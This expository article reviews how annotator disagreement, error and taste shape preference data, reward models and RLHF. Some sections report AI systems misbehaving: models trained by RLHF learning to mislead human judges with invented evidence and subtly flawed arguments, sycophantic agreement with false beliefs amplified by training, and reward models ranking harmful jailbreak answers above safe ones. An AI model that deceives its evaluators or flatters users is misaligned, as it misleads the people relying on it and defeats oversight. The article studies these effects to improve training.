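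Wang and colleagues acknowledge that score differences can reflect subjectivity or individual preference, and say they chose the 2-point limit to balance the amount of data against noise. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations with the creators' support, including the high-disagreement pairs missing from the main release, so researchers can now examine what the limit removed.

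The successor data set, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has a similar rule. It excludes comparisons with large remaining disagreements because the task may have been "overly subjective" or the annotators may have missed something important. The rule treats these two different problems the same way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes the data set's kappa of 0.89 partly to filtering. The annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, which the developers could have used to look for the cause of a disagreement.

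Sometimes there is also direct evidence of carelessness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators scored each AI answer, and about 8% of their scores differed by more than 2 points. These large gaps often came from annotators who gave several answers the same score very quickly, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on a task that took 150 on average. The researchers still excluded every answer whose scores differed by more than 1 point, about 16% of the total. Checking the timing first would have let them keep more honest disagreements.

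*CEI* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models interpret what people mean in context, takes a more careful approach. Three annotators choose an emotion for each scenario. If all three choose differently, an expert reviews the scenario to decide whether it is ambiguous or someone made an error, so low agreement alone doesn't count as evidence of poor work. But if two annotators agree, their choice becomes the gold label, and the third annotator's choice is usually dropped without review.

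### Two methods that estimate reliability during training

RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RE-PO*, trains an AI system directly on human comparisons while estimating how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that every comparison has a "noise-free preference", the label that developers would get if nobody made annotation errors. Let η be an annotator's reliability and p the probability that the AI system being trained assigns to that annotator's choice. The estimated probability that the label is correct is

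w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Suppose the system gives the short necklace answer a 20% chance of being the true preference, and an annotator with a reliability of 0.7 chooses it. Then w = 0.14 / 0.38, or 37%. Training gives 37% of the weight to the annotator's choice and 63% to the opposite choice, so the vote for the short answer counts in favour of the long one. The method also moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels, so a person who keeps choosing short answers will seem less and less reliable.

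Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with four training methods and two language models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares each answer with a reference answer. RE-PO raised win rates by up to 7 percentage points. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, the gains were 2.4 to 5.1 points, and gains were similar with a different AI judge.

In a separate test of the reliability estimates, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and added random errors to copies of a data set. RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true error rates, so it can measure carelessness. But none of the simulated annotators had different tastes. The main experiments couldn't test for differences in taste either, because their data sets don't identify annotators and RE-PO treated all the labels as if they came from one person.

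On MultiPref, most annotators received high reliability scores and a smaller group received much lower ones. Cao and colleagues call the second group noisy and say that its labels were systematically inconsistent with the preferences the model was learning. That description fits a person with a consistent minority taste just as well as a careless one. The paper's two detailed examples of distrusted labels look like mistakes, and neither concerns taste. In one, the user asked for a single number identifying a topic, and the preferred answer gave the number followed by a series of unrelated problems.

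*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, RGPO, which estimates a Dawid-Skene error table for each annotator, with "tie" as a third possible answer, and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Huang and colleagues assume a "latent true preference" for each comparison, though they say they don't intend to force one objectively correct answer. Even so, RGPO still counts a departure from the inferred preference as unreliability.

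RGPO inferred ties for 29% of MultiPref comparisons and 32% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, and it drops them all from training. When all votes counted equally, the share was about 12% in each dataset. The remaining comparisons get weights that depend on agreement, so the proofs and the necklaces would get the same weight. With the method's scaling factor set to 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a six-to-four split gets 0.51.

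The paper reports 36 comparisons between RGPO and standard training, across three training methods, two language models, two data sets and three scores. RGPO did better in 32 of them, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain, 20 points, came from a training method that had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

The HelpSteer2 results are weak evidence about individual annotators. The data set has no annotator IDs, so Huang and colleagues used each score's position in the list as a substitute, which gave them six "annotators" instead of about 1,000. They found systematic differences between positions and took them as support for the substitution. For example, the fourth and fifth positions had larger gaps between the scores of the two answers. But answers in HelpSteer2 got a fourth and fifth annotator only when the first three strongly disagreed. If the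 lists preserve that order, those positions mostly contain scores for contested answers, and the apparent reliability of those positions may depend more on the questions than on the annotators.

Neither paper tests whether its method can tell a careless annotator from a dissenting one. Researchers could test this by making two copies of an annotator's labels. They would reverse 30% of the labels at random in one copy, and the same number in the other, but only where the annotator had chosen the longer answer. RE-PO would probably give both copies a similar score, because it has only one number per annotator. RGPO's table would probably also be similar for both copies if the longer answer appeared equally often as A and B.

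Better win rates could come from removing mistakes or from strengthening a majority taste that the AI judge happens to share, so win rates alone can't distinguish the two.

### When mistakes pass for perspectives

Developers can avoid all these failures by keeping every label. The trouble starts when they interpret every label as a perspective.

In the worked example, 2,100 of the 10,000 labels differ from the majority. Of these, 1,500 express a minority taste and 600 are factual mistakes, so 29% of the apparent minority perspectives are wrong. On each factual question, about 12% of annotators would seem to hold an alternative view.

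Spam particularly harms small minorities. Suppose 3 of 100 annotators sincerely prefer an unusual answer and 10 others choose at random between the two options. The unusual answer will get about eight votes, five of them from people who may not have read the question. A developer who wants to represent the three sincere annotators would learn mostly from spam. Protecting minority views therefore requires some quality control.

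Misread instructions can look even more like a difference in perspective, because the people who misread them are consistent. Suppose a form asks which of two answers is more harmful, and 8% of annotators click on the one they think is better. They will agree with each other and probably repeat their choices when asked again. A researcher using a model of latent preference factors could easily conclude that these annotators have unusual views about harm. A gold question with an obviously dangerous answer would reveal the misunderstanding.

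Factual mistakes can also be widespread and sincere. Many people believe that antibiotics cure colds, and that belief is still false when a data set calls it a perspective. In other cases annotators don't hold the view their labels suggest. The VariErr annotators later rejected some of their own labels, and a data set that presented those labels as perspectives would attribute opinions to people who no longer held them.

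Direct evidence of how often this happens is scarce, but Zhang and colleagues provide some indication. They examined samples of disagreements and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one for the same disagreement:

| Contributing cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an AI answer | 14% | 24% |

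Treating all disagreement as noise would therefore be the larger mistake in these two data sets. Even so, errors in the answers contributed to up to a quarter of the disagreements, too many for developers to assume that every vote reflects a considered preference. The figures may also leave out some mistakes, because reading two answers can't show whether an annotator clicked the wrong one.

### Warning signs in an existing data set

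Several signs suggest that quality control has removed real differences of opinion:

- Each question has only one label, or a few labels that almost always match.
- Agreement rose when the developers deleted data, without any change to the instructions or training.
- The excluded annotators did as well on factual questions as those who stayed.
- The excluded annotators agree with each other. In the worked example, two of the 30 would agree on about 95% of all questions, whereas two people clicking at random would agree on half.
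- The excluded questions are mostly about matters such as style, humour or when an AI system should refuse a request.

Other signs suggest that mistakes remain in the data as perspectives:

- Plain factual questions show nearly as much dissent as questions of taste.
- The dissenting annotators often contradict themselves when they see a question again.
- Their written reasons misstate the facts or describe a different task.
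- They answer much faster than anyone could read the material.
- They give nearly every item the same label. CEI flags annotators who choose one emotion for more than 80% of scenarios. That threshold wouldn't suit every task, because a careful annotator should mark 90% of answers as safe if 90% of them are.

None of these signs is conclusive. For instance, excluded annotators might agree with each other because they share a false belief, and a fast annotator might be an expert.

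Readers of a paper often lack the information to check for these failures. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but described training for only 19% and released guidelines for 34%. They also often left out agreement scores and how the researchers had resolved disagreements. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation prominently. When these details are missing, a reader can't tell whether high agreement came from clear questions or from removing annotators who disagreed, though the researchers may have taken steps they didn't report.

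## What a reward model learns from each kind of disagreement

Developers train a reward model on the labels that pass quality control. The model can learn exactly the same thing from disagreement caused by difficulty as from disagreement caused by taste, but the consequences differ once developers train an AI system to earn high scores from the reward model.

### What a 60/40 split becomes

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the lead in score gives

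lead of A over B = ln(share who choose A / share who choose B)

For a 60/40 split this is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), which gives the lead of about 0.41 points for both the proofs and the necklaces.

Majority voting removes even this. Suppose a data set contains many similar pairs, and 60% of people would choose A in each. If the developers keep only the majority's choice, the lead depends on how many annotators they hired:

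| Annotators per pair | How often the majority chooses A | Lead that fits the majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.9 |

Developers who pay for more annotators would therefore get a more extreme score, even though opinion is as divided as before. This helps with the proofs if most people find the error, because the reward model then favors the right answer more strongly. With the necklaces, it makes the reward model strongly favor one option on the basis of a slight majority preference.

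The next stage of training can do the same to a reward model that kept the split intact. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of that stage, which amounts to

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the system gave the long and short necklace answers equally often before this training, a lead of 0.41 would make it give the long one 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches what the annotators wanted, but 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

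### How pooled preferences pick a winner

When a reward model scores three or more answers, it can give the top score to an answer that most people like less than one of the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of "hidden context" on annotators' choices, meaning anything that influences an annotator but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or a momentary slip. It proves that when hidden context affects the choices, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average win rate against the others.

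The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so it must have more wins in the data.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
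|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, but B gets the highest score because every annotator prefers B to C. The fitted scores imply that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

If the letters stand for styles of answer, B may be a sensible compromise, because it is nobody's last choice. But suppose they stand for proofs, only A is correct, and the 40% reject A because it uses a method they don't know. The reward model would then give its top score to B, a flawed proof, even though most annotators ranked the correct one first.

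The winner also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Without C, A would lead B by 0.41 points. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training will therefore follow Borda count only approximately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example, if the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6. The false votes would look the same as honest preferences for C.

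A reward model also loses information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI system that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants makes each of the 80% of users with high incomes one point worse off and each of the others 20 points better off. The average user gains 3.2 points, but 80% of users prefer the answer that leaves the grants out, so the reward model scores the answer that mentions them 1.39 points lower.

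Shirali and colleagues argue that a single system serving people with different preferences does best by maximising the average score, but developers can't learn that average from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious about averages, because maximising one can mean catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

### When the hidden context is the instruction

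Sometimes the missing information is which question the annotators were answering. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both receives the answers and the choices but not the instruction that the annotators were following.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, requests designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

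| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without the instruction | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. This can happen even if no annotator wanted harmful answers, because people who compare only helpfulness will often favour an answer that does what the user asked over a refusal.

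They then trained reward models that predict a distribution of possible scores for each answer, instead of a single number, to capture how much the answer's value varies with the hidden context. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels and 77% with the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The drop correctly indicated that the mixed labels depended on hidden context.

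When answers were compared by the means of these distributions, the models preferred the harmful answer slightly more often than the ordinary combined model did. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore judged each answer by the score it would fall below only 1% of the time. This cautious rule reduced the share of harmful choices to 20.3% for the first version and 13.4% for the second. Both were about 66% accurate on helpfulness.

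This is underspecification, so the developers could have avoided it by recording the instruction with each label. The result shows that a distribution can reveal missing context but not what kind, since a wide spread could equally come from careless annotators or from people with different tastes.

### Ten causes of contested choices

The best evidence about real disagreements comes from *Diverging Preferences*, which found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Four annotators judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs, and they could call a tie or rate one answer only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences for HelpSteer2's roughly 12,000 pairs from the difference between the two answers' scores.

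The researchers studied 100 contested pairs from each data set to draw up a list of ten causes.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
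| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too risky to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in an answer matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

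The percentages in each column add up to about 160, so a typical contested pair has more than one cause. Disputes over safety and refusals may be much more common in MultiPref because some of its requests came from a collection about harmlessness.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports this for style, which dominates both columns. But when annotators disagree about an answer that contains a mistake, some may have missed it.

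### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model that had learned about the disagreements would give contested pairs small gaps. Zhang and colleagues trained several on the two data sets, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. One type predicts HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly. Trained on combined labels, it produced these average gaps between the two answers:

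| Pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Strongly contested | 1.34 |

In strongly contested pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. These pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Their average gap was 85% of that for agreed preferences and wider than that for contested pairs in general.

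Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice made the models less decisive overall. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, a Bradley-Terry model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 79% when trained on majority choices and 67% when trained on all votes. The models also couldn't distinguish pairs that would divide people from pairs that wouldn't. In theory, training on every vote should teach a model to reproduce a 60/40 split as a narrow lead, but a reward model has to predict votes on new pairs from the text alone.

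Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When a model ranks pairs by how contested they seem, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks above a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For an ordinary reward model, the researchers treated a small gap as a sign that a pair was contested. They counted only strongly contested pairs as positives.

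| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Distribution over five scores | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

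Accuracy here means how often the model gave the higher score to the answer an annotator chose. The ordinary models were all slightly worse than chance at spotting contested pairs. Two much larger reward models, which other developers trained partly on HelpSteer2, did no better on MultiPref, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400.

### Scores with a spread

The last three models in the table are distributional. In the new mean-and-variance method, each answer's score follows a bell curve, and so does the difference between two scores. The method counts a difference of less than 0.5 points either way as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

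Suppose A leads B by an average of 0.3 points in two different pairs, but the difference varies much more in the second.

| Predicted judgment | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 27% |
| A slightly better | 34% | 19% |
| Tie | 60% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 5% | 16% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 18% |

A single score would not distinguish the two pairs. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted percentages are close to the annotators' judgments. It therefore uses ties and the strength of each preference, whereas the 2023 method by Siththaranjan and colleagues used only which answer won. The new method also allows the two scores to be correlated during training, because an annotator who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other.

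The model in the last row predicts how annotators' ratings would be distributed over HelpSteer2's five-point scale. It treats an answer as divisive if both the lowest and the highest ratings are likely.

On each data set, the best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the ordinary ones. Each test had only 55 to 75 strongly contested pairs, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The gain of 0.16 is probably real, but the difference between 0.573 and 0.582 is too small to distinguish from chance. Even with an AUROC of 0.648, the best model ranks a contested pair below an agreed one 35% of the time.

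These models predict whether people will disagree but not why, so a developer who saw a wide spread for the two proofs could easily conclude that proofs are a matter of taste.

### AI judges have the same problem

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often an AI judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
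| Most annotators saw a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was as decisive about strongly contested pairs as about agreed ones, and it tended to favour certain kinds of answer. Where annotators disagreed about whether a system should comply with a request or refuse it, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers were refusals, those that suggested professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly stated that the system couldn't comply won 22%. When a request was unclear, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant.

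A company may have good reasons for its system to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal, or to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. The judge would rate the system lower for following that policy. To see whether this affects an existing benchmark, the researchers used their five-score model to find the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a collection of real user requests. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's AI judge preferred the complying answer every time. On six other requests, one system asked for clarification, and it lost five of those comparisons.

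### What random errors do to the scores

Random errors shrink the gap between the rewards a model learns for two answers. If every annotator would prefer A after careful thought but picks B by mistake with probability s, the gap is ln((1 − s)/s). It is 3.9 points when s is 2%, 2.2 points at 10% and 0.41 points at 40%.

The score of a flawed answer therefore reflects how easily annotators notice the flaw, which may have little to do with how much the flaw matters. Suppose 40% of annotators miss a fatal error in a proof, and 70% prefer a longer answer to a shorter one of equal quality. The error lowers the proof's score by 0.41 points, while extra length raises it by 0.85. If the two effects add up, a long, wrong proof will outscore a short, correct one by 0.44 points.

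Some models try to allow for unreliable annotators. Liu and colleagues describe a common version that multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a reliability number for each person. Someone with a reliability of 1 would choose an answer with a two-point lead 88% of the time, and someone with a reliability of 0.5 would choose it 73% of the time. If half the annotators are of each kind, a reward model that ignores the difference will estimate a lead of 1.4 points instead of 2. But one number per person is crude, because an annotator may be reliable on cookery and unreliable on number theory. Liu and colleagues cite newer versions that let reliability vary with the type of question.

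The ranking can still be correct when the gap between scores is smaller. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank answers by their average value if the errors are independent and equally variable for every answer. That condition is plausible for clicks on the wrong button but fails when some answers are harder to judge than others.

In their simulation, every answer has a number between 0 and 1 and is normally worth that number. For answers at 0.8 or above, an unrecorded coin toss either doubles the worth or reduces it to zero, which leaves the average worth unchanged. An answer at 0.9 is therefore worth more on average than one at 0.7, but it has an average win rate of only 0.5, while the answer at 0.7 has one of 0.8. The fitted scores followed the win rates. Similarly, an original proof that half of the annotators find brilliant and half find incomprehensible could lose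 to a routine one.

### Learning to look right

When annotators make systematic errors, the reward model scores the worse response higher. If 60% of annotators pick the flawed proof because it reads more smoothly, the reward model scores it 0.41 points above the correct one, and training pushes the AI system to write more proofs like it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

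For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. A pilot had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

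They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per argument and ten minutes per program. Everyone earned more for correct judgments. The judges saw 250 questions per task, with answers from before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
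| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The judges' approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more often correct. With the first reward model, the judges ended up wrong more often than chance. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With the second, that share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

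The judges' comments help explain why. After training, the models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and made consistent arguments with subtle flaws, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. A detection method that reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

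The judges' mistakes on the reading questions reflect difficulty rather than taste, because people without a time limit had established the right answers. Judges with more than three minutes would presumably have made fewer mistakes. The problem is not limited to human judgment, since the reward in the programming result came from automatic tests that were too easy. Developers who replace annotators with automatic checks can have the same problem if the checks are weak.

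### Agreement as a systematic error

Later work has focused on sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with users when they are wrong. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that annotators in Anthropic's data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes that finding and a prominent later case, in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

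Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a modest bias among annotators can have a large effect on the system. Sycophancy increases, at least under light training, if answers that agree with a false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. The training formula given earlier can be used to calculate the rate of increase. Suppose a system agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and 60% of annotators prefer agreement, so agreement scores 0.41 points higher than correction.

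| Training pressure (β) | How often the system agrees with a false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The example gives all agreeing answers the same score. When scores vary within each group, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate under strong pressure, even if agreeing answers score lower than corrections on average. But if a system almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

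Shapira and colleagues proved that a particular measure of annotators' bias predicts whether the reward model will favour agreement. In their experiments, score gaps favouring agreement were common and shifted the system's behaviour in every set-up. They don't argue that annotator bias is the only source of sycophancy.

An annotator may vote for a response that agrees with a false belief by mistake, because they don't know the belief is false and have missed an error they would want to correct. Another may know it is false and still prefer a gentle answer that leaves it alone, so seeing the facts wouldn't change their vote. Shapira and colleagues count both votes as sycophancy because they define it by the falsehood of the belief. That definition suits developers who have decided that accuracy comes first, but it doesn't separate the mistake from the preference.

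### When several answers are acceptable

A choice between two answers also doesn't show whether the annotator would have been content with either. If everyone finds both necklace answers acceptable and 60% slightly prefer the long one, the reward model scores the long one 0.41 points higher. The difference would be the same if the other 40% found the long answer unbearable.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia directly whether AI answers were acceptable. The requests were about local life, on topics such as religion, language and work. Each of the 107 requests had three answers, and three participants judged every answer and gave a short reason. Participants accepted more than one answer to a request 70% of the time. For 85 of the requests (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues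 argue that a reward based on a single winner would discard the other acceptable answers.

The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of requests would have had two or more answers with majority approval. The participants' reasons are more persuasive. For example, one discarded answer interpreted a village proverb as a gentle invitation, while the winning answer gave practical advice.

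The study also reports that single-winner voting makes the first answer look dominant. The first answer won for 57 requests, the second for 36 and the third for 14, although a majority approved of each one for 73 to 80 requests. But 44 requests had a tie for first place. If the researchers gave ties to the answer listed first, that could explain much of its lead.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they say their sample can't show how common such cases are in Malaysia. A reward model trained on every vote wouldn't discard an answer that came a close second, but it would score that answer below the winner, and strong training on those scores would make the system give it less and less often.

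Chua and colleagues open with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it. They treat the two dates as valid from different points of view. The question is also underspecified, and an answer that gave both dates and explained the difference might well satisfy everyone. A reward model can't favour that answer over one giving a single date unless somebody includes it in the comparisons.

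## Matching the remedy to the cause

Once developers know that an item is contested, they can buy more votes, call in an expert, rewrite the question or keep the disagreement. A remedy that suits one cause of disagreement can waste money or make the labels worse when the cause is different.

### Five questions about a contested item

1. **Is information missing?** The developer writes down each plausible reading of the item, adds the fact that would settle it, and shows each version to new annotators. If the votes follow the added fact, the item was underspecified.
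2. **Do annotators repeat themselves?** If many of them switch when they see the item again, it is probably hard, or they have no preference about it.
3. **Do they fall into groups?** If a person's answers to other questions predict their vote on this one, they may have a lasting taste or a lasting false belief. One way to look for groups is to cluster annotators who agree, as Belay and colleagues did.
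4. **Do experts or discussion bring them together?** Several small groups should discuss the item separately, and each person should then vote in private. If nearly all the groups arrive at the same answer, the item was probably difficult. If each group agrees internally but the groups reach different answers, people may just be giving way to whoever argues hardest.
5. **Can the answer be checked?** A proof checker, a reference work or a measurement may settle the matter whatever the votes say.

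The fifth question takes priority over the other four because a shared false belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds, can look like a matter of taste on those four. A developer who can easily check an answer should start with the fifth question.

Running every test on every item would cost too much. Developers can instead test a sample of contested items of one kind, such as comparisons between responses that differ mainly in length, and apply what they learn to the rest of that kind.

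Here are three items with invented results, each starting with a 60/40 vote. The first is the pair of proofs, where annotators must say which contains an error. The second is the pair of necklace answers, and the third is the request to act as a PostgreSQL server.

| Test | Proofs | Necklaces | Database server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| New vote with a fact added | 61/39 | 58/42 | 94/6 or 9/91, depending on the fact |
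| Annotators who repeat their choice two weeks later | 62% | 88% | 86% |
| Vote of people who usually prefer long answers | 61/39 | 88/12 | – |
| Vote of everyone else | 59/41 | 18/82 | – |
| Private vote after discussion | 8/92 | 61/39 | – |
| Independent check | A proof checker rejects the second proof | None exists | – |

The database item needs only the first test. When the user asks for a realistic command line, 94% of annotators choose the answer with the prompt, and when the user asks for the server to introduce itself, 91% choose the other answer. Without that test, the item would have looked like a matter of taste, because 86% of annotators repeated their choice.

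In the necklace example, adding the recipient's age made no real difference. Votes depend strongly on whether people usually like long answers, and discussion changes almost nothing. A developer who ends the dispute by adding a line that asks for two sentences has made a rule about length without finding out what the user meant.

The proofs show the opposite pattern. Annotators often switch, and their other answers don't predict their votes. Most wrongly choose the first proof initially, but nearly all choose the second after discussion.

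### How far discussion can be trusted

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied discussion among 316 paid online workers on two tasks. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The other, which had official definitions, was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers first answered alone. They then joined groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two, argued by text chat in two rounds, and answered again privately. They could also call a case "irresolvable".

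Discussion made people more accurate on the sentences with a known answer. Two smaller comparison groups answered again without discussion, and one of them also saw how others had voted. Neither group improved detectably, although with only 24 and 26 people in them, the study could have missed a small improvement. The discussion group did significantly better than both.

The majority didn't simply win. In groups that began two against one, the original majority view prevailed about as often as it didn't.

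Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the study's regression, the odds of agreement were almost 90% lower when all members blamed taste than when none did, and about three-quarters lower for each of the other two causes. These results are weaker support for using discussion as a test than they appear to be, because people gave their reasons after the discussion, and a group that has just failed to agree has an obvious motive to call the question subjective. The type of task doesn't have that problem, and it had no significant effect. If anything, groups resolved sarcasm cases slightly more often.

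Groups can also agree on a wrong answer. When members said that a case needed more expertise, the groups that agreed were more likely to choose the wrong label. Participants had been promised a bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer, which may have encouraged some to give in. Comparing separate groups helps with this problem, and Schaekermann and colleagues gave their most ambiguous cases to as many as 16 groups each.

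The benefit can be larger when people respond to each other's actual reasoning. *Cicero* (2019) presents a system in which they do this by arguing live over several turns. It raised the average person's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the same kind of task about people and places, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that showed people general justifications.

Simulated discussion is so far a poor substitute for discussion between annotators. In a preliminary study for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models debated 336 utterances that two experts had labelled differently. Even when they started from the experts' original labels, the models reached the experts' eventual consensus only about half the time. If the experts usually settled on one of their two labels, choosing between those labels at random would have done about as well.

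### Remedies for difficulty

More votes help only if annotators are right more often than wrong. The table gives the probability that the majority is right on a question with two options, assuming independent votes.

| Each annotator's accuracy | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |

On a deceptive question, adding 20 votes makes a probably wrong answer almost certainly wrong. You can't tell from the votes which row applies, since a 60/40 split could come from either. Suppose annotators have 60% accuracy on four-fifths of the hard questions and 40% on the rest. Five votes per question would then give 61% correct labels and 25 would give 71%, but no number of votes would give more than 80%.

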